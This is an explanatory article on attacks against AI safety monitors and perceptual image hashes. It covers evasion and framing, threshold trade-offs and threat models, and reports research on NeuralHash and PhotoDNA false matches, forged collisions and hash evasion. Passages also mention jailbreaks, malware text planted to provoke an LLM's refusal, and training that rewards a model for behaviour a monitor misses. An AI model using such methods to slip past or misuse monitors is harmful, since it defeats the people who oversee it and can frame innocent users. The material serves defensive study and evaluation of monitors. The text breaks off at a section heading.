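# Evasion and framing attacks on AI safety monitors

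## What AI monitors do, and who tries to defeat or misuse them

An AI monitor is a system that scores material for harm, including what people send to an AI model, what the model produces, and the files people store and share. Companies use monitors to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or hacking, find known images of child sexual abuse, remove hate speech from social media, and detect malicious software. A safety filter is a monitor whose score determines whether the operator blocks something, reports it, or lets it through.

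People attack monitors either by shaping harmful material so that it passes or by shaping harmless material so that it raises an alarm and causes trouble for somebody else. Both practices are older than chatbots. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter without making it hard to read. Spammers misspelled telltale words, and in 2005 they moved the whole message into an attached picture. When filters began checking for known spam pictures, spammers added random noise to the pictures.

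### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most monitors compute a function f that takes an input x, such as a prompt or a whole conversation, and returns a numerical score f(x). The operator chooses a threshold τ, and the monitor flags x if f(x) > τ and otherwise lets it pass. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitors for Google's language model this way, with scores between 0 and 1.

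A false negative is harmful material that the monitor does not flag. A false positive is harmless material that it does flag. Moving the threshold trades one for the other, and real counts show how. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried a monitor for hacking requests on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about computer security, at two thresholds. Their percentages come to these numbers of requests:

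| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 676 | 787 |
| Harmful, missed (false negatives) | 324 | 213 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 15 | 43 |
| Harmless, passed | 735 | 707 |

The lower threshold caught 111 more harmful requests and flagged 28 more harmless ones, in a test where more than half of the requests were harmful. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, in a stream of a million, the same rates would produce about 37,000 extra false alarms along with the 111 extra catches.

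A threshold's false-positive rate also depends on the traffic the monitor sees. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds beforehand using a separate collection of harmless sessions, so that the monitor would flag at most 1% or at most 5% of them. The 5% threshold then flagged 5.73% of the harmless security questions in the table, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's false-positive rate unless the vendor also describes the traffic used to measure it.

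Choosing τ also requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose it by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. They wanted the monitor almost never to flag ordinary users, but accepted occasionally flagging someone who asked about a famous data breach. Their results also show that a low miss rate can come with a high false-alarm rate. One of their designs missed just 0.8% of a set of known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards, but it flagged 44% of long harmless inputs.

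An operator can use two thresholds instead of one. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compares each message's score with two cut-offs and labels the message spam, not spam or unsure. Kramár and colleagues do something similar with two monitors, the second of which needs more compute. Cases that the first monitor scores very low pass, those it scores very high are flagged, and the second monitor decides the rest. Sending about 8% of the cases to the second monitor gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also have a two-stage design, and Anthropic points out that more false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer look rather than a refusal.

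### The main kinds of monitor

Hash matching looks for copies of known images. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that images that look alike get equal or close codes. The system compares each new image's hash with a list of hashes of known illegal images. The score is the distance between two hashes, so a low score means a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash are the best-known examples. Hash matching can recognise only copies and near-copies of images on the list, so it misses new images of abuse.

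Trained text classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have labelled as safe or unsafe, and they can flag text that nobody has seen before. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained further for this one job. It judges whether a conversation is safe or unsafe and names the category of violation (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*). The category can matter as much as the verdict, since an operator may treat a flag for violent crime differently from one for spam.

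An operator can also have a general-purpose language model judge the material against a written policy. Such a judge needs no special training, and the operator can change the policy by rewriting it. But a second model must then run on everything the first one handles. Judges also do not always apply the policy they are given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a test in which text counts as unsafe only if it spells out usable steps of a harmful procedure. Some models blocked requests that merely mentioned such a procedure.

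A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built, run with one additional graphics processor, cut the model's output speed by 0.6%. In long sessions where a model worked with software tools, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language-model judge held to the same 5% limit on false alarms. On single requests, the judges did better at low false-alarm rates, so the ranking depends on the material. Unlike a text monitor, which can be used with any model, a probe is tied to the internal layout of one particular version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines this weakness.

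### Ordinary error, evasion and framing

The judge that blocks a question for mentioning a dangerous procedure has made an ordinary, unintended error. Evasion means deliberately causing a false negative, and a forced false alarm is a false positive caused on purpose. Framing means using a forced false alarm to make an innocent person or service bear the consequences of a flag.

An operator can estimate a monitor's ordinary error by sampling normal traffic and checking the verdicts, but that estimate reveals little about how the monitor performs under attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attacker who chooses the distribution of inputs and concentrates them where the classifier's mistakes do the most harm. A monitor that errs on one in ten thousand harmless messages may err every time on a message built to trigger a false alarm.

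An attacker may force false alarms to discredit a monitor rather than to frame someone. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack meant to make human moderators distrust a tool for detecting manipulated text, so that the company wastes the moderators' time or abandons the tool. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about spam. If a filter hides enough legitimate mail, its owner is likely to switch it off, so forcing false alarms is an indirect way for spammers to evade it.

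The security literature also describes these attacks with the terms "integrity" and "availability", but uses them inconsistently. Barreno and colleagues call an attack an integrity attack when it aims for a false negative, and an availability attack when it aims, usually, for a false positive. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an integrity violation more broadly, as forcing a system to make predictions that suit the attacker. A planted false alarm could therefore fall under either term. Neither term quite fits framing, where the worst harm may be an accusation rather than a loss of service.

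### What a threat model has to settle

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence is supposed to withstand. For a monitor, it must specify who is adjusting inputs until they get the score they want, what access they have, which error they want the monitor to make, and what resources the attack takes. It must also specify who is harmed if the attack works.

The most familiar attacker is a user with an ordinary account. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) draws on 5,002 real posts that got past the moderation of shopping, social media and local-service platforms until other users reported them. The posts fall into five groups: advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Much of this is disreputable commerce, so the people behind it have a strong incentive to keep trying.

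An attacker can also use innocent people to trigger a monitor. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who puts harmless-looking pictures on public websites. When users download these pictures and include them in requests to an AI service, the service's monitor rejects the requests. The users don't know why, and the attacker never needs to contact the service. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) considers an attacker who corrupts 5% of the entries in the monitor's hash list to watch chosen places through other people's photographs, and reports a success rate above 40%.

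The optimiser can also be a training process, with no human attacker. If a developer rewards a model for outputs that its monitor scores as harmless, training will also favour harmful behaviour that the monitor misses. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would withstand such training. When they replayed successful jailbreaks against it, the share that went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the program that wrote those jailbreaks did not receive the probe's verdicts, so it could not adapt to them.

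Attackers' access to a monitor ranges from white-box, where they know its inner workings, to black-box, where they see only its answers, with partial knowledge in between. NIST studies white-box attacks because they test the worst case. Such access is sometimes realistic, since anyone can download an open-weight monitor such as Llama Guard. For black-box access, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) assumes an ordinary account holder who learns whether a post passed and, on some platforms, a confidence score. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker knows what task a classifier performs, and so roughly what data it learned from.

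Evading a system and framing somebody with it can also require different access. According to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post on Apple's plan to scan photographs, an uploader who wants to evade the system needs to know the hashing algorithm, while an attacker who wants to frame somebody also needs at least one hash from the system's list. A list on a company's server is hard to get at, but one stored on every user's phone may be discoverable, as *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns.

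Attacks also differ in whether any error of a given kind will do (indiscriminate) or the attacker needs a specific one (targeted). A spammer may not care which of a hundred advertisements gets through, but someone who wants to frame a particular person needs an alarm on that person's account.

Evading a monitor takes money and queries, and the disguise can make the material less effective. Barreno and colleagues note that heavily obfuscated spam may sell less. Crude methods are often enough. NIST reports a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that someone had altered to get past it by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation, so a defence that stops only optimised attacks would have missed them.

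Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they say their argument does not depend on it. This is a bad assumption for framing attacks because it leaves out the victim's losses. When a monitor flags an innocent customer, the operator may lose one subscription, while the customer may lose much more. An operator who sets the threshold based on its own losses will therefore accept more of these errors than the customer would.

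### One classifier in three positions

Take a single text classifier, with a single threshold, and put it to three uses.

In the first case, the monitor blocks answers in a chat. The likely attacker is the user, who has black-box access and wants a false negative. The user sees each refusal immediately and can rephrase and try again many times without penalty. If an attempt works, the victims are people outside the conversation. To force a false alarm, an attacker has to get material into another person's request. The result is usually a refused answer, which is a nuisance, though it could do harm in a medical or financial service.

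If the same flag closes an account, evasion becomes harder, because a failed attempt may get the account closed and the feedback comes late. Framing becomes more effective, since one well-placed message or picture may be enough, and the target could lose years of mail and photographs or be reported to the police. Barreno and colleagues imagined a dishonest merchant who gets a filter to block traffic to a competitor's shop, and closing the competitor's account would help that merchant just as much. The threshold that suited the chat is probably too low here, even though the classifier and its error rates are the same.

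In the third position, the classifier screens files for a security team. The attacker may be a malware author, who may be able to test files against a copy of the same product before releasing them. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) lists the two failures in malware detection: missing malicious files and mistaking harmless ones for malware. False positives go to analysts, who can correct them, so each one does less harm than a closed account. But a team that gets too many false alarms may stop reading the queue. Where software acts on the flag without an analyst, forgery becomes useful to attackers again. Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who sends hostile traffic that seems to come from an innocent computer, so that the defence cuts that computer off. Malware authors may also plant text meant to trigger a language model's caution, so that it refuses to examine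 the file.

### Why resistance to evasion does not bring resistance to framing

Educated Guesswork explains the conflict between preventing evasion and preventing framing, which is clearest in image hashing. A cryptographic hash, the kind software uses to check that a download is intact, almost always changes if a single pixel changes. An uploader can therefore evade a list of such hashes by altering one pixel, but making an innocent picture that matches a given entry is impractical. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, which makes evasion harder but also lets a forger adjust a picture step by step toward a chosen hash.

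Loosening the detection threshold also makes framing easier. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), thresholds wide enough to make evasion of on-device image scanning harder would probably flag more than a billion images wrongly every day. A framer who found one of these accidental matches would not need to forge one. Hooda likewise found that more robust detection of illegal images increased the scope for surveillance.

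The evidence from language models is more direct. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether posts were hateful, then showed them false feedback from a supposed human reviewer who argued for the opposite verdict. Under the attack that combined a shifted standard with a made-up explanation, the small open model Gemma4-E4B abandoned 8.03% of its correct "hateful" verdicts and 66.27% of its correct "normal" ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Because the attack works through a reviewer's comments rather than the post itself, these percentages do not carry over to other monitors, but they do show that a good result in one direction is not evidence about the other.

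Most testing has nevertheless focused on evasion. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues thought that attackers with no influence over training rarely forced false alarms, probably because they had easier ways to deny service. In 2026, Shi and colleagues found that developers had still hardened monitors mainly against evasion.

A monitor that tells harmful from harmless material more accurately can become better at resisting both evasion and framing, so the two goals do not always conflict. But some of the best protections help against only one of these attacks. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) notes that evasion merely makes a scanning system useless, whereas forged matches allow an attacker to frame or monitor innocent users. Apple's plan had three safeguards against forgery: a secret hash list, a second hash to check each match, and human review before any report. All three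 make it harder to turn a forged match into an accusation. They do not help find an abuse image whose hash the uploader has changed, because the system never passes that image on for review.

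## Measuring accidental false matches first: NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

An operator needs to know how often false matches happen by accident before it can tell how many more an attacker can force.

A tester can measure accidental false matches with only a large collection of harmless material and a working copy of the monitor, without knowing how the monitor works inside. As with text monitors, the number of false matches depends on the material. Apple's NeuralHash produced none on about 200,000 pictures without people, and a dozen on a similar number of pictures of faces.

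### How the two hashes work

To compute a perceptual hash, the software first puts the image into a standard form, usually by shrinking it to a fixed size. It then measures some visible features and turns the measurements into the hash.

NeuralHash measures the features with a neural network. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, the software shrinks the image to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a network with 1.8 million adjustable parameters. The network was trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its cropped or rescaled copy, and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. Its output is a list of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 128-dimensional space. Ninety-six fixed planes cut through that space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the point is on. Two points close together fall on the same side of most planes, so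 similar images get equal or nearly equal 96-bit hashes. The distance between two hashes is the share of bits that differ.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, uses no neural network. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a likely version from public information. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. In each square, it separately adds up the rises and falls in brightness, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. The hash is 144 numbers (36 × 4), or 1,152 bits. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, have since given the first mathematical description of a function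 with the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images.

Researchers usually compare two PhotoDNA hashes x and y by taking the Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², over their 144 numbers. Microsoft has not said which distance or threshold it uses. Steinebach recommends a threshold between 150 and 175. If all 144 numbers differed by the same amount, a distance of 150 would mean a difference of 12.5 in each, on a scale that runs to 255. PhotoDNA needs some tolerance because two hashes of that length will hardly ever be equal unless the images are identical. NeuralHash hashes are short enough that a tester can check for exact equality.

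### A dozen false matches among 202,599 faces

The most thorough public test of accidental matches comes from *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium. They treated NeuralHash and PhotoDNA as black boxes, putting images in and reading the hashes that came out, and did not alter any images to force a match.

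The researchers used two public sets of photographs, one without people and one, CelebA, of celebrities' faces. They made four more sets from CelebA by blurring the whole picture lightly, moderately or heavily, or by blurring only the face. People who distribute abuse images sometimes blur faces to hide who is in them, so a monitor will have to process such pictures. Each of the six sets held 202,599 images. Within each set, the researchers looked for images with the same hash and checked by eye whether they showed the same picture. They counted doubtful cases as the same picture, so their count of false matches may be too low.

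If NeuralHash's 96 bits were independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first accidental match would be expected after about 2⁴⁸ images, or 280 trillion. The researchers found no accidental matches among the pictures without people, as theory predicts, but the first match among unblurred faces came after about 2¹⁶ images, or 66,000.

| NeuralHash on faces | False matches | Images involved | First false match after | Duplicates missed |
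|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 12 | 24 | about 70,000 images | 64.7% |
| Light blur | 12 | 25 | about 38,000 | 65.9% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 12 | about 70,000 | 77.3% |
| Medium blur | 126 | 260 | about 6,200 | 57.9% |
| Heavy blur | 270 | 588 | about 3,100 | 47.3% |

The last column covers false negatives. CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, which should have the same hash as the images they match. NeuralHash gave different hashes to between 47% and 77% of them. (The paper's own counts imply slightly more, about 50% to 78%.) These rates may overstate how often NeuralHash misses copies. The researchers' examples of near-duplicates include the same picture with a different colour filter, but also two shots of one person in a very close pose. Giving two separate shots different hashes is arguably not an error for a system built to find copies of known files.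 The test also counted only identical hashes as matches, whereas Apple's documents, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, indicate that close hashes count too. Accepting close hashes would lower the miss rate and add false matches.

The researchers reported these results privately to Apple, which reproduced all of them, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. Apple had dropped its plan to scan users' photographs in December 2022, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose it has not disclosed. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model on its computers without explanation. The new model produced 12 false matches on unblurred faces, the same number as the old one. It produced 50 on lightly blurred faces, compared with 12 for the old model, and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred faces, compared with 270.

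### How many bits the hash is really worth

A 96-bit hash that produces a match after 70,000 pictures behaves like a much shorter one. We can estimate how much shorter by counting pairs of images. N images form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 202,599 images form 20.5 billion. If a hash had n fair, independent bits, any two unrelated images would match with probability 1/2ⁿ. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of N, the first match tends to appear when N is around 2 to the power n/2, long before N reaches 2ⁿ. This is the birthday calculation, named after the puzzle of how few people it takes before two of them probably share a birthday.

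If NeuralHash's 96 bits were random and independent, the expected number of matches among 20.5 billion pairs of images would be far below one quadrillionth. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 matches among that many pairs of unblurred faces, or one for every 1.7 billion pairs. Since 1.7 billion is about 2^30.7, NeuralHash had an effective length of 30.7 bits on these images.

The researchers work from q, the number of images that share a hash with at least one unrelated image:

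q = N × (1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(N−1)), which is close to N²/2ⁿ when matches are rare.

Solving for n gives an effective length of about log₂(N²/q). With q = 24 it is again 30.7, and with the 588 images from the heavily blurred set it is 26.0. For the medium and heavy blurs, the researchers checked that the formula also predicted how the number of matches grew as they hashed more images. The other sets had too few matches for that check, so the researchers repeated it using only 56 of the 96 bits, where matches are more common, and found that the formula closely agreed with the match counts.

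Some of the missing bits are lost to bias. A bit that equals 1 in half of images agrees between two random images 50% of the time, but a bit that equals 1 in 80% of images agrees 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so it does less to tell images apart. In a sample of 30,000 unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits equalled 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, while none did on pictures without people. Bias explains only a small part of the loss, though, because if the bits were this biased but still independent, the first match on unblurred faces would be expected after 2^43.5 images.

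The rest of the loss comes from bits that depend on one another. Two independent fair bits should be equal about half the time. On unblurred faces, 14% of all pairs of bits were equal less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% on pictures without people. On heavily blurred faces, the share rose to 48%. A likely reason is that CelebA's portraits all show a single face in the middle, looking at the camera. The network would then place them all in a small region of its output space, where many of the 96 planes either don't separate any portraits or split them the same way as another plane.

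Finding no false matches in 20.5 billion pairs of pictures without people shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one in 7 billion, which corresponds to an effective length of at least about 33 bits. Such pictures produce false matches less often than faces do, but a test of this size could not have shown whether their effective length is anywhere near 96 bits.

### From colliding images to a rate per photograph

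Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extend their results to larger collections. For unblurred faces, they estimate a false positive rate of 0.06% for a million images, 0.55% for ten million and 5.46% for a hundred million. Each rate is the share of images in a collection that match at least one other image in the same collection. A monitor instead compares each user's photographs with a fixed list, so the last figure does not mean that a service holding a hundred million photographs would wrongly flag one in eighteen.

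For a list of D hashes, the chance that one innocent photograph matches something on it is

p = 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^D, or roughly D/2ⁿ,

where n is the effective length. Suppose the list holds a million hashes, a round number chosen for illustration. With 30.7 effective bits, p is a million divided by 1.74 billion, or about 0.06%. That is one innocent face photograph in 1,700, however many photographs the service stores. With a list of 100,000 hashes it would be one in 17,000. With a million hashes and heavily blurred faces, it would be about one in 67.

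The number of false alarms still grows with the number of photographs checked. At the rate of one in 1,700, a person with 10,000 face photographs should expect about six accidental matches. These matches alone would not have exposed the account, because Apple planned to act only after about 30.

### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

The Leuven researchers report PhotoDNA results for unblurred faces and for both ends of Steinebach's recommended range. They ran leaked code, and say their results hold for the version in use today. Microsoft has discussed the findings with them.

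At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the duplicates and produced one false match, between two faces at a distance of 144, after about 131,000 images. At 175, it missed 17.8% of the duplicates but produced 32 false matches, the first after about 25,000 images. By the birthday calculation, PhotoDNA's effective length was 34.2 bits at 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. With an illustrative list of a million hashes, one innocent face in about 20,000 would match at 150, and one in about 600 at 175.

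At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA produced more false matches than NeuralHash despite having twelve times as many bits. A longer hash does little to prevent false matches when the system accepts every hash within some distance of the target, because each entry on the list then matches many hashes. PhotoDNA also uses its range unevenly. Steinebach hashed 160,000 varied photographs and found that the 144 numbers in each hash averaged 64, whereas an even spread between 0 and 255 would average 127.5.

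The figure for the stricter threshold comes from a single match in some 20 billion pairs, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about forty times lower to about five times higher. The 32 matches at the threshold of 175 give a much more reliable estimate.

Steinebach's own results were more favourable. He tested 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses, a deliberately hard case, and found no false matches at a distance of 200 or less. He also compared 600 randomly chosen photographs from a general collection with about 160,000 others. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph, and the next closest, at a distance of 221, seemed to come from a single series of shots. He concluded that a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise, with no false matches and about 99% recognition after many ordinary changes such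 as compression and resizing.

The two studies' results on false matches are compatible, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present theirs as contradicting Steinebach's. Steinebach's two tests covered about 100 million pairs, while the Leuven test covered nearly 20 billion. At the rate the Leuven researchers measured on faces at a threshold of 175, Steinebach should have expected about 0.16 false matches, so it is unsurprising that he found none. He warned that his experiments were tiny compared with practical use, where a service may check billions of images a day against a larger list, and that operators might need a lower threshold.

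The studies differ more on missed copies, but they tested different kinds of copies. Steinebach made his own by compressing, resizing or cropping each photograph. PhotoDNA recognised nearly all of the compressed and resized copies, but at a threshold of 150 it missed most of those with a modest crop. The Leuven researchers used duplicates already present in CelebA, which included filtered images and similar poses. To estimate how many known images would go undetected, an operator has to find out how those images are altered in circulation.

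### What the official figures count

Apple and the supporters of PhotoDNA have quoted very small error rates. Much of the gap between those rates and the Leuven results comes from counting different things.

Apple (2021) promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It calculated this figure by assuming that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photograph in a million, then requiring enough matches before flagging an account to bring the rate per account below its target. The assumption was cautious by Apple's own measurements, which found three false matches when the company compared 100 million photographs with hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of abuse images. But the illustrative rate for faces, one in 1,700, is nearly 600 times the rate Apple assumed. If the higher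 rate held for some users' photographs, Apple's calculation would no longer support its promise for those users.

The error rate usually quoted for PhotoDNA is one in 50 billion. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, called it the "expected error rate" and did not explain where it came from. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, and one of them was to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. The figure may therefore have started as a design target and later been reported as a result. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), a report on the voluntary scanning of messages, still gives one in 50 billion as the false positive rate of some tools.

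Farid's testimony also doesn't make clear whether the rate is per image or per comparison. If he meant one innocent image in 50 billion, as the 2008 requirement suggests, then at the stricter threshold and with a list of a million hashes, the Leuven results are about 2.5 million times worse. If he meant one comparison between two hashes in 50 billion, the Leuven researchers found one false match in about 20 billion comparisons, and a single false match is too few to distinguish the two rates. At the looser threshold, the Leuven rate would be about 80 times his. Even if the claim is true per comparison, it is much less reassuring than it sounds, because with a list of a million hashes it means one false match for every 50,000 innocent photographs.

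Companies that already scan report another kind of rate, the share of flagged items that reviewers fail to confirm. Google told the Commission that in 2024 its reviewers failed to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%. This rate depends heavily on how much illegal material passes through the service.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
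| One in a trillion (Apple) | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Calculated from an assumed rate per photograph |
| Three in 100 million (Apple) | Photographs wrongly matching NCMEC's hashes | Company's own test |
| One in 50 billion (Farid) | Images or comparisons, unclear which | No method given |
| About 0.06% (from Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) | Innocent faces matching a list of a million similar faces | Extrapolated from 12 NeuralHash matches |
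| 0.54% (Google, in the European Commission's report) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm | Operating data, 2024 |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say Meta's published error figure after appeals is in line with their estimates. That figure is also a share of the items the company acted on, so the agreement is not evidence for their rate per photograph.

### How far the results on faces carry over

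The largest uncertainty is whether celebrity portraits resemble the images a monitor compares in practice. Both images in every pair of the Leuven test came from CelebA, so the rate of one in 1,700 assumes that a user's photographs resemble the pictures behind the list in the way that two celebrity portraits resemble each other. Real abuse images often contain faces, but they vary much more in framing, setting and pose. More than 70% of the people in CelebA are white, and the test cannot show whether the error rate is the same for other groups.

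Apple's measurements suggest that real lists produce far fewer false matches. Besides the 100 million photographs, Apple compared about 500,000 pornographic images of adults with NCMEC's hashes and found no false matches, whereas the illustrative rate would have produced nearly 300. The two results could be consistent if NCMEC's list held only about 10,000 hashes, but Apple did not give its size. A simpler explanation is that some pictures of people are easier to tell apart than portraits of celebrities. This does not conflict with Apple's confirmation of the Leuven results, which concerned how NeuralHash behaves on the researchers' images.

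However, Apple ran the test itself, and some users could have a much higher false-match rate than the average over 100 million photographs. The rate may be higher for someone whose library is mostly portraits, or blurred or low-quality pictures of people, but Apple published no breakdown by type of picture.

Only an organisation that holds a real list can settle the question. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked several for help with testing on real material, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. To run this simple test, the operator takes a sample of its own harmless traffic, sorts it by type of picture, compares it with the list it actually uses, and publishes the number of false matches, the threshold and the size of the list. The companies that reported to the European Commission did not give separate error rates for each technology. Microsoft, which processed 9.6 billion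 items in 2024, answered that it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

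## Deliberate collisions and missed matches in image hashing

The false matches in the previous section were accidental. An attacker can also alter an image to force a false match or prevent a true one, and between 2021 and 2026 researchers did both to the best-known image hashes.

### Why a tolerant hash is easier to forge

NeuralHash reduces the 388,800 colour values of a 360-by-360-pixel image to 96 bits. A huge number of possible images therefore share each hash, and a forger needs only one that looks innocent. The forger can search for it step by step, because a perceptual hash changes gradually with the image.

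Each bit of the hash flips when the network's output crosses one of 96 planes. With that many planes, an image is likely to lie close to at least one, so a barely visible alteration can change its hash. An operator can compensate by accepting hashes that differ from a listed one by a few bits, but this gives the forger more hashes to aim at. If up to two bits may differ, 4,657 hashes match each listed one.

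Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning*, a blog post on scanning for child sexual abuse material, argues that accepting easier forgery in return for harder evasion made sense while companies hashed images on their own servers with a secret algorithm. Once attackers know the algorithm, both attacks become easy. The post also questions whether the trade is worth making, because if nearly all the images that PhotoDNA flags are exact copies of listed files, a cryptographic hash would catch them with practically no risk of forgery. The author knew of no public figures on how many flagged images are exact copies.

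A different hash design might limit forgery. Educated Guesswork mentions using an eight-by-eight miniature of the image as the hash. A forgery would then have to resemble the original when shrunk, which would make it a poor way to frame someone. But anyone with the hash could see roughly what the original showed.

### From the first collision to attacks on a laptop

Apple announced its scanning plan in early August 2021. On 18 August, a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a working copy of NeuralHash, reverse-engineered from Apple's software. Within hours, someone else had produced two clearly different images with the same hash, according to Motherboard's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*.

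Two images with the same hash are harmless unless that hash also matches one on the list. To frame someone, an attacker has to give an innocent-looking image a particular hash. By 8 September, *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a running collection of reactions, linked to a web page of such images, kitten pictures that all had the same hash as a picture of a dog.

Apple told Motherboard that the published code was a generic version, not the one it would use for scanning. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, thought collisions hardly mattered, because a forger could only annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images until Apple learned to filter them out.

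*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* then measured how often such attacks succeed, using white-box access to a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. The researchers hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for a list of abuse images, then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that the hash of each matched that of a dog photograph. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. The researchers targeted the dog hash that was already closest to each picture's own. An attacker who knows only a few listed hashes has fewer targets to choose from, and would probably fail more often or leave more visible traces.

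Evasion was easier. The researchers changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures. When they limited themselves to a few pixels, they still changed 98.21% of the hashes, altering 21.5 of the 129,600 pixels on average. A single flipped bit counted as a success, which would defeat only a system that requires identical hashes. But the researchers could also flip half of the bits in every picture's hash with little visible damage, so accepting close hashes would not have solved the problem. Among ordinary photo edits, which require no knowledge of the hash, moderate compression changed about 2% of the bits, while the most disruptive edits changed more than a third.

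PhotoDNA and PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook published in 2019, are not neural networks, so the usual methods of attacking neural networks did not apply directly. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) attacked both as black boxes, using a leaked copy of PhotoDNA and Facebook's public code for PDQ. They took 30 random pairs of pictures and tried to give one picture in each pair the hash of the other. All 30 attempts on PDQ succeeded, though with more visible noise than on PhotoDNA. For PhotoDNA, the paper reports 17 successes in its main account but 25 to 27 in its tables, depending on the variant. An attempt took three to four hours.

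Prokos and colleagues counted two PhotoDNA hashes as a match if the differences between their 144 numbers added up to no more than 1,800. Every pair within the previous section's Euclidean threshold of 150 also meets this one, but some pairs meet only this one, so some of these forgeries might fail against an operator that uses the stricter Euclidean threshold.

Prokos and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate each hash and attacked the imitations. None of the resulting forgeries worked on the real hashes. The imitations were inaccurate, and better ones might do more damage, but the failure suggests that keeping the real function away from attackers helps.

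In March 2026, Deryck and colleagues showed that PhotoDNA itself is easy to attack. They described the function mathematically and showed that it is piecewise linear, so small changes to an image usually produce proportional changes in its hash. An attacker can therefore calculate which alteration to make. Their forgeries and evasions had success rates at or near 100% and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They could make the hashes match exactly, so a stricter threshold would only somewhat reduce the image quality of forgeries. They also recovered the rough shapes in an image from its hash, which PhotoDNA's designer had claimed was impossible. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version now in use.

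### The case for robustness

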